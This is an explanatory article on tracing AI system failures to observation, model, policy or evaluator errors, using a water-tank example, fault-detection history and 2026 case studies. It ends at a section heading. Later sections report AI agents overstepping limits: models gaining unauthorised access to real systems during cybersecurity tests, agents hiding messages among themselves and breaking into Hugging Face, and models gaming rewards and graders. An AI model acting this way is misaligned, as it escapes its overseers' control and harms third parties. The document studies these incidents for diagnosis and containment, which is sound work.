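# Locating the Source of an AI System's Bad Outcome: Observation, Model, Policy and Evaluator Errors

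## The parts of a decision pipeline and the errors each can make

Most AI systems that take actions, such as running pumps, managing investments, booking travel or moving a robot's arm, work through a similar chain of steps. The system observes its surroundings, predicts (openly or implicitly) what its possible actions would lead to, and chooses one. A gauge, a test program or a person then evaluates the result. This chain, including the evaluation, is the *decision pipeline*. When an outcome is bad, the fault may lie in any part of the pipeline. *Attribution* means using evidence to assign the bad outcome to one or more of those parts.

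### From the situation to the verdict

A decision pipeline starts with the true situation, such as the amount of water in a tank. The system can't access this directly, so it relies on an *observation*, which includes both the raw data, such as a sensor reading, camera image or database record, and what the system infers from it. A *predictive model* forecasts what will happen if a given action is taken in a given situation. The *policy*, a rule or process, then selects an action. The action changes the world and produces an outcome, which an *evaluator* turns into a score or verdict. In a system that runs continuously, the outcome becomes the next situation and the process repeats.

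Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, describes nearly the same chain for software that manages an investment portfolio, running from observations through beliefs, forecasts and actions to utility. The framework uses the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting without a full view of the world. The system's beliefs are the probabilities it assigns to each hidden state the world might be in, and it updates them with every observation. A classical theorem, which Dixon restates, shows that an optimal policy needs no other information about the past. This is a good reason to check beliefs separately from decisions, since every later step depends on them and even a careful forecast from a wrong belief will usually be wrong. The framework comes from a single-author preprint with one case study, but the underlying theory is decades old.

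### Four errors, and the comparison that reveals each

An *observation error* is a gap between the true situation and either the information that reached the system or the system's reading of that information. To find one, an investigator compares the system's picture of the situation with an independent record of it. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of scored test tasks) for agents that work with changing geographic information, allows this comparison by keeping one archive of what the agent saw and did and another of the state of the world at the time. An observation error can occur even when every instrument works. In Dixon's example, a system's list of possible economic conditions has only one entry for inflation, so the system will classify an orderly expansion and a stagflation the same way, however good its data.

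A *model error* is a gap between predicted and actual consequences when the inputs to the prediction were right. A predictive model that receives a wrong water level will forecast a wrong final level, but this alone is not evidence against the model. Testing the model requires rerunning it with the true situation and the action the system actually took, then comparing its forecast with what happened.

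A *policy error* occurs when the system chooses an action that is worse than another available one, judged by its own predictions and objective. An investigator can therefore identify the error by comparing the predicted results of the available actions, without observing the outside world. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) applies a related rule to agents on long tasks, counting a step as an error only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point. Under this rule, a run can contain an error and still succeed because a later step made up for it, so a good outcome does not rule out a policy error.

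An *evaluator error* is a score or verdict that does not match what the people responsible wanted to measure. An evaluator produces a *false failure* when it marks a correct result wrong, and a *false pass* when it marks a wrong result correct. Identifying these errors requires knowing what those people intended, which logs seldom record, so someone has to write it down or ask them.

A single system can make several of these errors. *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026) reports a hand inspection of ten failed episodes in a simulated environment. It attributes about 40 percent of the failures to misperceived images, about 10 percent to errors in the plan and about 10 percent to a judge that was too strict. The rest were retrieval misses and lessons that the system had generalised too far, which can't be assigned to one of the four families without a closer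 look. Ten episodes are far too few to make these percentages reliable.

### A tank that must stay below 90 cm

A controller must keep the water in a tank below 90 cm. It reads the level from a sensor and predicts how far the water will rise over the next hour if the pump stays off. If the reading plus the predicted rise is 90 or more, it runs the pump. Otherwise it leaves the pump off to save electricity. At the end of the hour, the evaluator records the level from a separate gauge and counts 90 or more as a failure. In each of the four cases below, the controller left the pump off and the gauge recorded 95. All figures are in centimetres.

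| Case | True level at start | Sensor reading | Predicted rise | Actual rise | Predicted final level | True final level | Gauge | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a. Observation error | 80 | 70 | 15 | 15 | 85 | 95 | 95 | 10 |
| b. Model error | 80 | 80 | 5 | 15 | 85 | 95 | 95 | 10 |
| c. Policy error | 80 | 80 | 15 | 15 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| d. Evaluator error | 70 | 70 | 15 | 15 | 85 | 85 | 95 | 10 |

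In case a, the sensor reads 10 cm low. The model predicts the rise correctly, and the policy is right to leave the pump off at a predicted level of 85 cm, but the tank ends up over the limit. In case b, the sensor is right, but the model predicts too little water. In case c, the controller predicts 95 cm but still leaves the pump off. In case d, the controller does everything correctly and the water stops at 85 cm, but the gauge reads 10 cm too high, so the verdict of failure is wrong.

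The last column gives the *residual*, the difference between a measured value and the value predicted for it. It is 10 in cases a, b and d, and a little arithmetic shows why:

residual = (true starting level − sensor reading) + (actual rise − predicted rise) + (gauge − true final level)

The brackets hold the errors of the observation, the predictive model and the evaluator, in that order, and the residual gives only their sum. It has no term for the policy, because it compares the forecast for the action taken with the measurement that followed, however good or bad that action was. The residual is therefore zero in case c even though the tank went over the limit.

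Suppose an engineer has only the log, which contains the sensor reading, the predicted rise, the command to the pump and the gauge reading. In case c the log shows a forecast of 95 and no command to pump, which is suspicious. In case b it shows a predicted rise of 5, and anyone who knows that the same inflow usually brings 15 will check the prediction first. But cases a and d leave identical logs, with a sensor reading of 70, a predicted rise of 15, no pumping and a gauge reading of 95, so no analysis of the log can distinguish a bad sensor from a bad gauge. The engineer needs to measure the tank with a rod at the end of the hour, which would show 95 in case a and 85 in case d. Even a rod reading of 95 would rule out only a bad gauge, because a tank that really began at 70 and rose by 25 would have left the same log. To rule that out, the engineer also needs a rod reading from the start of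 the hour.

### The origin in fault detection and isolation

Control engineers have worked on this problem, which they call fault detection and isolation, for half a century. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) distinguishes detection, which is deciding whether any fault is present, from isolation, which is locating the fault exactly. Isolation is significantly harder because ideally it should work even when several faults occur at once.

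An early landmark is Beard's 1971 dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on systems that reorganise themselves after a failure, which *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (2023) still cites. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) covered methods ranging from filters sensitive to specific failures to statistical tests on the gap between prediction and measurement. *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*, a status report from MIT to NASA by Bueno, Chow and colleagues in the same year, defined separate failure types for an aircraft's state and for its sensors. It also defined a probability of "cross detection", the chance that a detector built for one type of failure fires when another type has occurred. An alarm for case a of the tank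 that used only the log would fire every time case d occurred, so its probability of cross detection would be 1, the worst possible value.

The usual remedy for sensor faults was redundancy. Merrill (1988), in *Sensor Failure Detection for Jet Engines*, describes how the control system of the PW2037 engine compares two like sensors to see whether they disagree, then compares both with an estimate calculated from other information to find which is faulty. The estimate saves the cost and weight of a third sensor, but Merrill's survey includes a demonstration that inaccuracies in the engine model appear as biases in the residuals, so a model error can be mistaken for a sensor fault.

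Later work applied the same separation to systems that learn. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) uses the behaviour of a robot, a simulated agent or a person to infer whether mistakes come from "blind spots", meaning features of the situation that the actor cannot represent, or from other sources such as noise in execution and systematic faults in the policy. Machine learning also added a possible source of error that a sensor monitor does not check, the cost function, which is the formula that scores the system's behaviour. In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Ng lists it alongside the simulator and the learning algorithm as possible causes when a helicopter controller trains in simulation and then flies badly.

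### The evaluator as objective and as test

An evaluator can serve as an *objective* or as a test. An objective, such as Ng's cost function, is the quantity that engineers build or train the policy to maximise or minimise, so it shapes the policy before the action. A test determines success or failure after the action. In the tank example, the objective combines the 90 cm limit with the price of electricity, and the test is the gauge with its own threshold.

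An error in the objective changes the system's behaviour, whereas an error in the test changes only the report, as in case d. Suppose someone had typed 100 instead of 90 into the controller's objective. With a level of 80 and a predicted rise of 15, the controller would forecast 95 and leave the pump off. The log would be identical to the one in case c, but the policy would have done what its objective required. Scoring both actions under the objective as written distinguishes a policy error from an objective error. If pumping scores better, the policy is at fault, and if it scores worse, the objective is. Dixon notes more generally that a policy can be internally consistent and still optimise the wrong thing.

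Errors in the test role are easy to underestimate because a published score seems to describe only the system. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audited nine public benchmarks in which an AI system must apply a "policy", here meaning written rules, to a case. Some benchmarks could reject answers that the rules supported and accept incomplete decisions. Correcting the reference answers and scoring changed the measured results, including the differences between systems, although the systems' responses did not change. The audit examined selected cases and does not give an error rate for any whole benchmark.

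A scoring rule can also be correct but too narrow. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel-booking agent that gets its client to the right destination but makes a purchase without the required approval. A test that checks only the destination would wrongly pass this agent. The paper also notes that many tests rely on simulated users, and that a simulated user who always cooperates can make an agent look more reliable than it is. Wang and colleagues have not yet validated their proposed testing method empirically, but both problems follow from the way such tests work.

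The same evaluator often fills both roles. For example, the program that scores a benchmark may also supply the reward in training, so an error in the test becomes an error in the objective. A controller trained on the faulty gauge in case d would learn to keep the tank's true level below 80, wasting electricity until someone checked the gauge.

### What the four families leave out

Some bad outcomes involve none of the four errors. The simplest cause is chance. A controller with accurate odds and a sensible policy will still sometimes face a storm that had only a 1% chance of happening.

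A system can also fail in carrying out the action. If the controller orders the pump to run and the pump has seized, the observation, the forecast and the choice may all have been right. The log has to record the command separately from the pump's motion, or this case will look like a policy error. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that can also take in images by having them steer a simulated robot through kitchen tasks that required it to search for hidden information. Execution failures, such as a missed grasp or a gripper slipping off a handle after an appropriate decision, made up 21, 19 and 18 percent of the failures of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, respectively.

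Liu and colleagues also tested the physical skills in isolation, supplying the hidden information, and the three systems succeeded in 80, 81 and 72 percent of attempts. This supports the view that most failures had other causes. But testing one part in isolation can also give a misleading picture of how it performs in the full task. The systems opened a drawer or cabinet in 30 to 60 percent of the isolated trials and in 75 to 90 percent of attempts during full tasks, possibly because they had got used to the controls by then.

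The software that runs the system can also have faults. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) describes a trained decision system that scored 8.6 percent at day 14 of its evaluation. The developers traced the score to an export step that had packaged an untrained version of the network instead of the trained one. After they fixed this, the system matched its reference policy 99.8 percent of the time at day 14, though some of the gain may have come from changes they made to the input scaling and training procedure in the same round. Nobody could have found the export fault by studying only the system's decisions, because the trained policy had never been running.

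In agents built on language models, faults of this kind include broken test environments, defective tools and instructions that never reached the model. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) has a rule that judges labelling such failures must attribute them to the environment, grader or tool if it was faulty, even if the agent also recovered clumsily. The rule guards against the natural tendency to blame the part whose reasoning is easiest to read.

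### When one language model observes, predicts and chooses

In the tank, the sensor, predictive model and policy are separate, so an engineer can read the values passed between them. Dixon keeps this separation by using the language model only to turn documents and market data into probabilities, and handling the portfolio in separate calculations. In many other agents, one language model receives the text or images and returns an action, with no intermediate values to read directly. The terms of the pipeline then describe jobs rather than separate components. The four comparisons still apply, but the investigator has to prompt the language model for the intermediate values.

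In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested seventeen fast systems, most of which score a supplied list of actions in a single pass without writing out any reasoning, and one reasoning model for reference. On each of 19,663 test states, the systems answered factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying, and a separate question about what to do next. No answer fed into another question. For the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85 percent of wrong actions occurred in states where the system had answered every factual question correctly. When a system got at least one fact wrong, its action was still correct in 62 to 70 percent of states.

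The result suggests that these systems mostly read the facts correctly but choose the wrong action. That inference depends on which questions were asked. If two states share the same correct answers but call for different actions, the answers cannot determine what to do, and a wrong action does not show that the choice alone was at fault. Li and colleagues therefore check whether, for each set of correct answers, at least one action is right in every state that shares them. On artificial states built to pass this check, systems that read every fact and decided perfectly from the facts alone lost 20 to 45 points when they had to do both from the raw history. Ordinary code that chose an action from the systems' own factual answers was right 96 to 100 percent of the time. Natural states were less clear-cut. In one simulated household environment, telling a leading system its next sub-goal raised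 its accuracy by 16 points, while no set of facts added more than 5.

These results do not map fully onto the four families, because the factual questions cover the present state, the past and what the rules permit, but not what an action would bring about. A "facts right, action wrong" result can therefore come from a model error as well as a policy error, and separating them would take a further question about consequences. Similarly, the results in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a study of agents in text-based grid worlds, suggest that some failures arise in the step from available information to action, but the measurements do not by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

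When an agent chooses what to look at, observation errors are hard to separate from policy errors. In the kitchen tasks of Liu and colleagues, the most common failure was missing evidence, at 43, 43 and 46 percent for the three systems, compared with 23, 31 and 25 percent for wrong decisions. Missing evidence is an observation error by definition, because something true about the kitchen never reached the system. But the cause was usually the robot's choice of what to open, rather than its cameras. Most often the object was in a drawer, cabinet or box that the robot never opened, although that hiding place had typically appeared in its images five or more times. Hiding places that never came into view accounted for only 1 to 2 percent of failures.

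The remaining 13, 7 and 12 percent were side effects, as when the robot tipped a mug to read the label underneath and spilled the balls inside it. A robot that did not foresee the spill made a model error, and one that bumped into an object by accident had a fault in execution. Liu and colleagues state that they cannot tell the two apart from their data.

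## Why the source should be found before the repair

Each part of a decision pipeline needs its own kind of repair. Engineers recalibrate a sensor, retrain a predictive model, rewrite a decision rule or correct a gauge. The wrong repair can be worse than none, because it may alter a part that was working. The tank is simple enough that we can check every combination of fault and repair.

### Four repairs for four sources

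Suppose each fault recurs every hour, so the log records many hours like the one described earlier. An engineer who has only the log chooses one of four repairs. All figures are in centimetres.

| Source of the failure | Raise sensor readings by 10 | Retrain the predictive model on the log | Make the policy pump at every forecast of 90 or more | Lower gauge readings by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a. Sensor reads 10 too low | Cures the fault | Teaches a rise of 25 where the truth is 15 | Changes nothing | Hides a real failure |
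| b. Model predicts a rise of 5 where the truth is 15 | Adds a sensor error that offsets the model error | Cures the fault | Changes nothing | Hides a real failure |
| c. Policy leaves the pump off at a forecast of 95 | Adds a sensor error, and the pump stays off | Changes nothing | Cures the fault | Hides a real failure |
| d. Gauge reads 10 too high | Adds a sensor error, and the pump runs needlessly | Teaches a rise of 25 where the truth is 15, and the pump runs needlessly | Changes nothing | Cures the fault |

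Of the sixteen combinations, four fix the fault, four change nothing and eight add an error to a part that was working. Lowering the gauge readings is the most dangerous mistake, because the gauge would show 85 when the water was at 95.

Retraining deserves the closest look because people often try it first. Vardhan (2026), in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, says the industry instinctively responds to failures by retraining or replacing the model, partly because accuracy figures are visible and familiar. Vardhan also claims that most failures begin elsewhere, in data pipelines, routing or infrastructure, but gives no figures, so the claim is best read as an engineer's impression.

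In the tank example, retraining sets the model's hourly rise to the gauge reading at the end minus the sensor reading at the start. In case b this gives 95 − 80 = 15, which is correct. In case c it also gives 15, which the model already predicted. In cases a and d it gives 95 − 70 = 25, so retraining creates a model error where there was none.

The consequences in cases a and d differ. In case d, the controller now forecasts 95 from a true level of 70 and runs the pump, although the water would have stopped at 85. It will waste electricity whenever the tank starts the hour between 65 and 75. In case a, the new error cancels the old one. The sensor reads 70, the model adds 25, and the forecast of 95 is right. But if the sensor drifts to 20 too low, a true level of 80 will produce a forecast of 85 and the tank will go over the limit again. If a technician instead makes the correct repair and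 replaces the sensor, every forecast will be 10 too high, and the controller will behave worse than before because it will start pumping needlessly.

None of this is visible in the log. After retraining, the residual falls to zero in cases a, b and d, and the recorded failures stop. An engineer who judged the repair by the log would accept it in all three cases, but would be right only in case b.

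The same confusion can misdirect reforms outside engineering. Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, separates failures of information from failures of the systems that process it. The main example is a US missile strike in February 2026 that killed 165 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. A preliminary military investigation blamed a targeting database that had wrongly listed the school as a military facility for at least a decade. Santoro argues that a human analyst using that database would have reached the same conclusion, so the remedy is to verify and update the records. Santoro did not test this claim, but the reasoning is sound because it keeps the input the same and considers whether a different decision-maker would have changed the outcome.

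Santoro also notes that "data" can mean the examples used to train a system or the inputs it receives in operation, and that the two need different remedies. Retraining on better examples would not have corrected the entry for the school. Santoro proposes that investigators examine both the information and the system before closing an inquiry with a finding about either, so that they don't stop at the first fault they find.

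### What a diagnosis is worth

Diagnosis takes time and can be wrong, and trying a repair is another way to learn about the cause. Whether to diagnose first therefore depends partly on how much time and effort it takes.

Suppose retraining costs 100 and fixes half of all failures, while a small repair costs 10 and fixes the other half. The engineers don't know in advance which kind of failure has occurred, so if the first repair doesn't work, they make the other one. Assume for now that diagnosis is free.

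| Strategy | Cost if the failure needs retraining | Cost if it needs the small repair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain first | 100 | 110 | 105 |
| Make the small repair first | 110 | 10 | 60 |
| Diagnose perfectly | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Diagnose with 80% accuracy | 102 | 30 | 66 |

The last row averages over right and wrong diagnoses. A right diagnosis costs 55 on average and a wrong one means paying for both repairs, so the overall average is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 110 = 66.

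Retraining first is the worst choice. But the small repair costs so little that trying it first brings the average cost within 5 of what a perfect diagnosis would achieve, and below that of a diagnosis that is right 80 percent of the time. Even a free diagnosis would need to be right more than about 91 percent of the time to do better. Trying the small repair first has a lower average cost than retraining first as long as it cures more than one failure in eleven.

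These figures understate the consequences of a wrong repair, because they hold only if the repair does no damage, engineers can reverse it, and they can see at once whether it worked. Retraining the tank's predictive model in case d does damage, and engineers can't see at once whether it worked. They also can't reverse it if nobody kept the old version.

Suppose each wrong repair also does harm that costs 100. Making the small repair first is wrong half the time, so its average cost rises from 60 to 110. Diagnosis with 80 percent accuracy is wrong a fifth of the time, so its average cost rises from 66 to 86. The two strategies break even when the harm is 20, or 70 if the diagnosis itself costs 15. Delay adds to the harm, because a wrong repair that goes unnoticed for a month allows another month of failures.

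Finding the source first matters most when a wrong repair does harm, is hard to undo, or has effects that are slow to appear. If a team suspects one line in an agent's instructions, and can remove it and rerun reliable tests in ten minutes, it should usually just try that.

### Three bugs that looked like a worse model

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in the infrastructure that ran the models, though an obvious guess had been that the models themselves had got worse.

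The earliest bug was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers intended for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8 percent of requests, but a routine change to the balance of traffic on 29 August raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour. A user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent back to it, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. A separate misconfiguration, deployed on 25 August, occasionally made Claude produce out-of-place text, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The remaining bug was in a compiler, the software that translates the model's calculations into instructions for a chip. This bug sometimes excluded the most probable next word.

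Retraining the model would not have fixed any of these faults. A new model would have used the same router, servers and compiler, so users would have had the same complaints after an expensive training run. Anthropic instead corrected the routing, reversed the faulty deployments and replaced an approximate calculation with an exact one.

The bugs were hard to find because they overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic's own evaluations gave false passes, missing the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

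The compiler bug had a history similar to that of the retrained tank controller in case a. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable word sometimes disappeared, so they added a workaround. The following August, they fixed what they believed was the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. The mismatch was real, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the method for finding the most probable words, and removing it exposed that bug to users.

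Anthropic reversed the change on Sonnet 4 even though it could not reproduce the compiler bug there. The decision makes sense because undoing a recent change takes little work, while leaving a real bug in place can do considerable harm.

A similar episode followed in March and April 2026, when users reported that Claude had become worse at coding. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the reports to three changes in the products built around the models. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. The third was an instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline.

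The bug that cleared old reasoning was an observation error, because the agent no longer received a record of its earlier thinking. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They found the effect of the length instruction by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of tests than before to see what each line did. One test showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic fixed the bug and reversed the reasoning default and the length instruction, all without retraining.

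### The objection that there is no root cause

Some people who study accidents think the search for a source is misguided. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook, a physician concerned with patient safety, argues that systems such as hospitals and power grids have so many layers of defence that a single fault rarely gets through. An accident needs several faults at once, each necessary but none sufficient alone, so Cook concludes that there is no root cause to isolate and that naming one reflects a social need for blame. Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applies the argument to failures of web services. It adds that engineers who are uncomfortable discussing mistakes may rush an investigation and settle for too simple a cause.

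This objection applies to a variation on the tank example, in which the sensor reads 5 cm too low and the model predicts a rise of 10 cm instead of 15. When the true level is 80 cm, the controller forecasts 75 + 10 = 85 cm and leaves the pump off, and the water reaches 95 cm. Correcting either fault would have raised the forecast to 90 cm and turned the pump on, so neither is the sole cause, as Cook says.

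But attribution does not depend on finding a single root cause, and an engineer still gains by knowing about both faults. If each fault was necessary, correcting either would have prevented this failure, so the engineer can compare the costs of the two repairs. The engineer also learns that one repair would not prevent every such failure. With both faults present, the tank goes over the limit from any starting level between 75 and 85. Correcting one fault narrows that range to between 75 and 80, and only correcting both eliminates it.

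Cook argues that the mix of hidden faults in a complex system keeps changing, so the combination that caused an accident is unlikely to recur, while each safeguard added afterward brings more complexity and more ways to fail. The removal of Anthropic's workaround, for example, was a well-intended repair that exposed another bug. The argument is much weaker for steady faults. A sensor that always reads 10 cm too low will cause the same failure every time the water is at the wrong level, and a faulty router will keep misdirecting requests until someone corrects it. Cook's treatise is about rare disasters in well-defended systems, but many AI failures are common and not well defended against.

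Cook warns that people who know how an accident ended tend to overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand, and this applies to both kinds of failure. An investigator who knows that the tank reached 95 may blame the policy for not responding to a risk that never appeared in its inputs. Investigators can guard against this by judging each part by the information it had at the time, but only if someone has kept that information.

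### When retraining works without a known cause

Broad retraining can sometimes correct a fault that nobody has located. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's investigation of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

The company's initial report, in July 2026, described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The test environments had been connected to the internet by mistake, and the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic later studied three of the four incidents in more depth by rereading the transcripts, rerunning models from selected points with the evidence altered, and examining the models' internal activity. Its researchers concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, discounting signs that the systems were real. The repair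 therefore had to include changes to the models as well as better isolation of the tests, which had been the main fix under the initial explanation.

The researchers then looked for the root cause of the biased reasoning and found no single one. Even so, adding more training environments designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the added training helped. Anthropic claims only that the training may explain some of the improvement.

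This is a limited exception to the rule of finding the source first. The researchers had not traced the behaviour to its origin in training, but they knew which behaviour to reduce and had a separate test to measure it. Without both, they could not have told whether retraining had helped.

Retraining can also strengthen a fault if the training tasks reward it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to take harmful actions to raise its score. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several publicly available models. The experiment concentrated flaws that would normally be scattered among many sound tasks, so it doesn't show what such training usually does.

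Anthropic faced a milder version of the problem in February 2026, when a model in training began to exploit the way its work was scored. It discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy, but it also changed the training environments to keep the model from relearning the same habits. During a freeze of about a month in April, an audit flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for defects, including broken tasks and rewards that could be cheated. More training in those environments would have been a poor way to correct the model's faults, because the environments had helped cause them.

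### Contain the harm, then look for the cause

Finding a cause can take weeks, and a system left running may keep doing harm. *Containment* means stopping further harm before finding the cause, for example by pausing the system or rolling it back to an earlier version. This is possible because containment requires knowing only what to stop.

For instance, the tank's operator could run the pump continuously while engineers investigate, without knowing which case applies. If the pump works, this keeps the water below 90 cm in cases a, b and c. In case d it wastes some electricity.

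But containment can destroy evidence. If the operator replaces the sensor before anyone has compared it with a measuring rod, engineers may never know whether the sensor or the gauge was wrong. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, therefore includes both stabilising the system and preserving its data in the first step of an investigation. The next steps are to build a common timeline covering the software, the infrastructure and any physical equipment, and then to try to reproduce the failure under controlled conditions.

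Rolling back several changes at once has a similar drawback, because the failures may stop without engineers learning which change caused them. Engineers can reverse one change at a time when the harm is mild, but when it is serious they should reverse them all and test the changes later on an isolated copy.

The evidence worth keeping follows from the comparisons that reveal each type of error.

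| Evidence | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Inputs exactly as the system received them | To compare them with an independent record of the situation |
| Predictions, saved before the outcome | To test the predictive model without the influence of hindsight |
| The options that the system considered, with their scores | To see whether it passed over a better action |
| Versions of the model, instructions, tools, settings and scoring code | To rebuild the system that failed, which may differ from the current one |
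| Random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices | To repeat the same run |
| Verdicts and the measurements behind them | To rescore the outcome if the evaluator was wrong |
| Repeated runs from the same starting point | To distinguish a regular fault from chance |

Cleaned or summarised inputs are a poor substitute for the originals, because the cleaning step may contain the fault. Many systems also record only the action they took, so the other options are easy to lose.

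The record of a failure needs to include the conditions of the run as well as the random seed, because the seed alone does not always make the failure repeatable. Anthropic's compiler bug, for example, appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had debugging tools on.

Repeated runs matter because one rerun is weak evidence when a system behaves differently each time. If a fault causes failure in 30 percent of runs, a single rerun will succeed 70 percent of the time with the fault still present. Ten independent reruns will all succeed only about 3 percent of the time. Good behaviour should be checked with repeated runs too. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a research model stopped after identifying the systems it had reached as real. When researchers reran it from points in the transcript, it carried on in most cases, so stopping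 the first time may have been luck.

Keeping all this takes storage and reduces privacy. Anthropic had difficulty examining user conversations in 2025 because of controls that protected its users, and weakening those controls to speed up the diagnosis would have been questionable. A company can instead keep full records of its own test runs and ask users to submit examples of bad answers. Anthropic says such examples helped it isolate the bugs.

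### The pauses of 2026

The largest recent examples of containment came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside the limits of their tests.

Resuming tests before finding the source of a problem can also be dangerous. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service at the start of July. The security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed. But the people leading the response did not yet know that agents had been using the service to communicate with one another, and the repair did not address why they were misusing it. Rebuilding the service erased the agents' messages, but within days they had found another way to communicate. Later that month, in a more serious incident, they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

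OpenAI responded more cautiously after discovering that incident. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped using its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each type of work separately before letting it restart. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its large frontier training run stayed on hold until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place.

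Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. During these pauses, it added monitoring that could block dangerous actions and moved high-risk tests to more secure environments. The company acknowledged that containment and monitoring do not explain why the models acted as they did, and investigated that question separately. Most of the paused training had resumed by the end of August, before that investigation was complete.

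Restarting because safeguards have improved is reasonable if they would work whatever the cause turns out to be, but that is hard to establish in advance. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company repaired before resuming training on 1 October.

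The exercise tested the barriers around the models but did not examine why the models might try to cross them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

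## Checking the evaluator

It is usually best to start an investigation at the end of the pipeline, by checking the verdict. If the verdict is wrong, there may be no failure to explain. In case d of the tank, an engineer could spend days checking the sensor, the predictive model and the policy without finding anything, because the water never reached 90 cm. Checking the verdict is also often quick. Dipping a rod into the tank takes a minute, and running a known correct solution through a grading program seldom takes much longer.

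People still skip checking the evaluator. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which AI agents repair software that no longer runs or write engineering programs from a specification. They logged 28 defects in the benchmark's grading programs and materials, all but one of which they had at first blamed on the language model. The check can wait only when the harm is plain without any evaluator, as when water is running across the floor and there is no need to test the gauge before acting.

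A benchmark's evaluator has two parts that can fail separately. The *materials* are the task statement and the answer key, which may be a number, a worked solution or a program. The *grader*, which may be a person, a language model or a program, compares a system's result with the key. Researchers often call a grading program a verifier.

### Submitting results of known quality

An investigator can begin by giving the grader a correct solution. If the grader rejects it, the investigator has found a defect in the evaluator without having to study the AI system. The investigator can also give the grader an empty submission, which should fail. Both tests are worth repeating because some graders are inconsistent.

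*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied such controls to the official graders of several benchmarks. One benchmark, MCP-Atlas, tests how agents use software tools and relies on a language model as judge. On 25 of its 500 tasks, the judge did not accept every claim in the official answer when given that answer word for word. On 72 tasks, it gave two different verdicts on identical input, even with its randomness setting at zero.

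A grader that passes both controls can still be badly wrong, because neither control tests whether an agent can cheat. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automatically generated test tasks for agents over 1,451 rounds. The two controls eliminated 349 candidates, and a separate AI reviewer, which read the task and its grader, then rejected 638 that had passed. The reviewer most often reported a shortcut that earned the reward without the intended work, which it found in 565 rounds. In 255 rounds, the grader imposed a requirement that the instructions never mentioned.

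A reference solution is also a poor check on the key if the same program produced both, because the grader then only compares the program with itself. Liu and colleagues found a timing error that this kind of check had missed, although the error contradicted an example in the task's specification. They noticed it only when three language models produced identical logs, all one step earlier than the reference. Their remedy is to work out some expected values by hand.

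Liu and colleagues also recommend an "achievability probe," in which someone solves every case by the method given in the instructions and records how accurate the result is. This can reveal, for example, that a grader requires an answer within 0.1 percent when the prescribed method gets no closer than 0.5 percent. The first time they ran the probe, they found four tolerances that the prescribed methods did not meet.

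### Having experts regrade a sample

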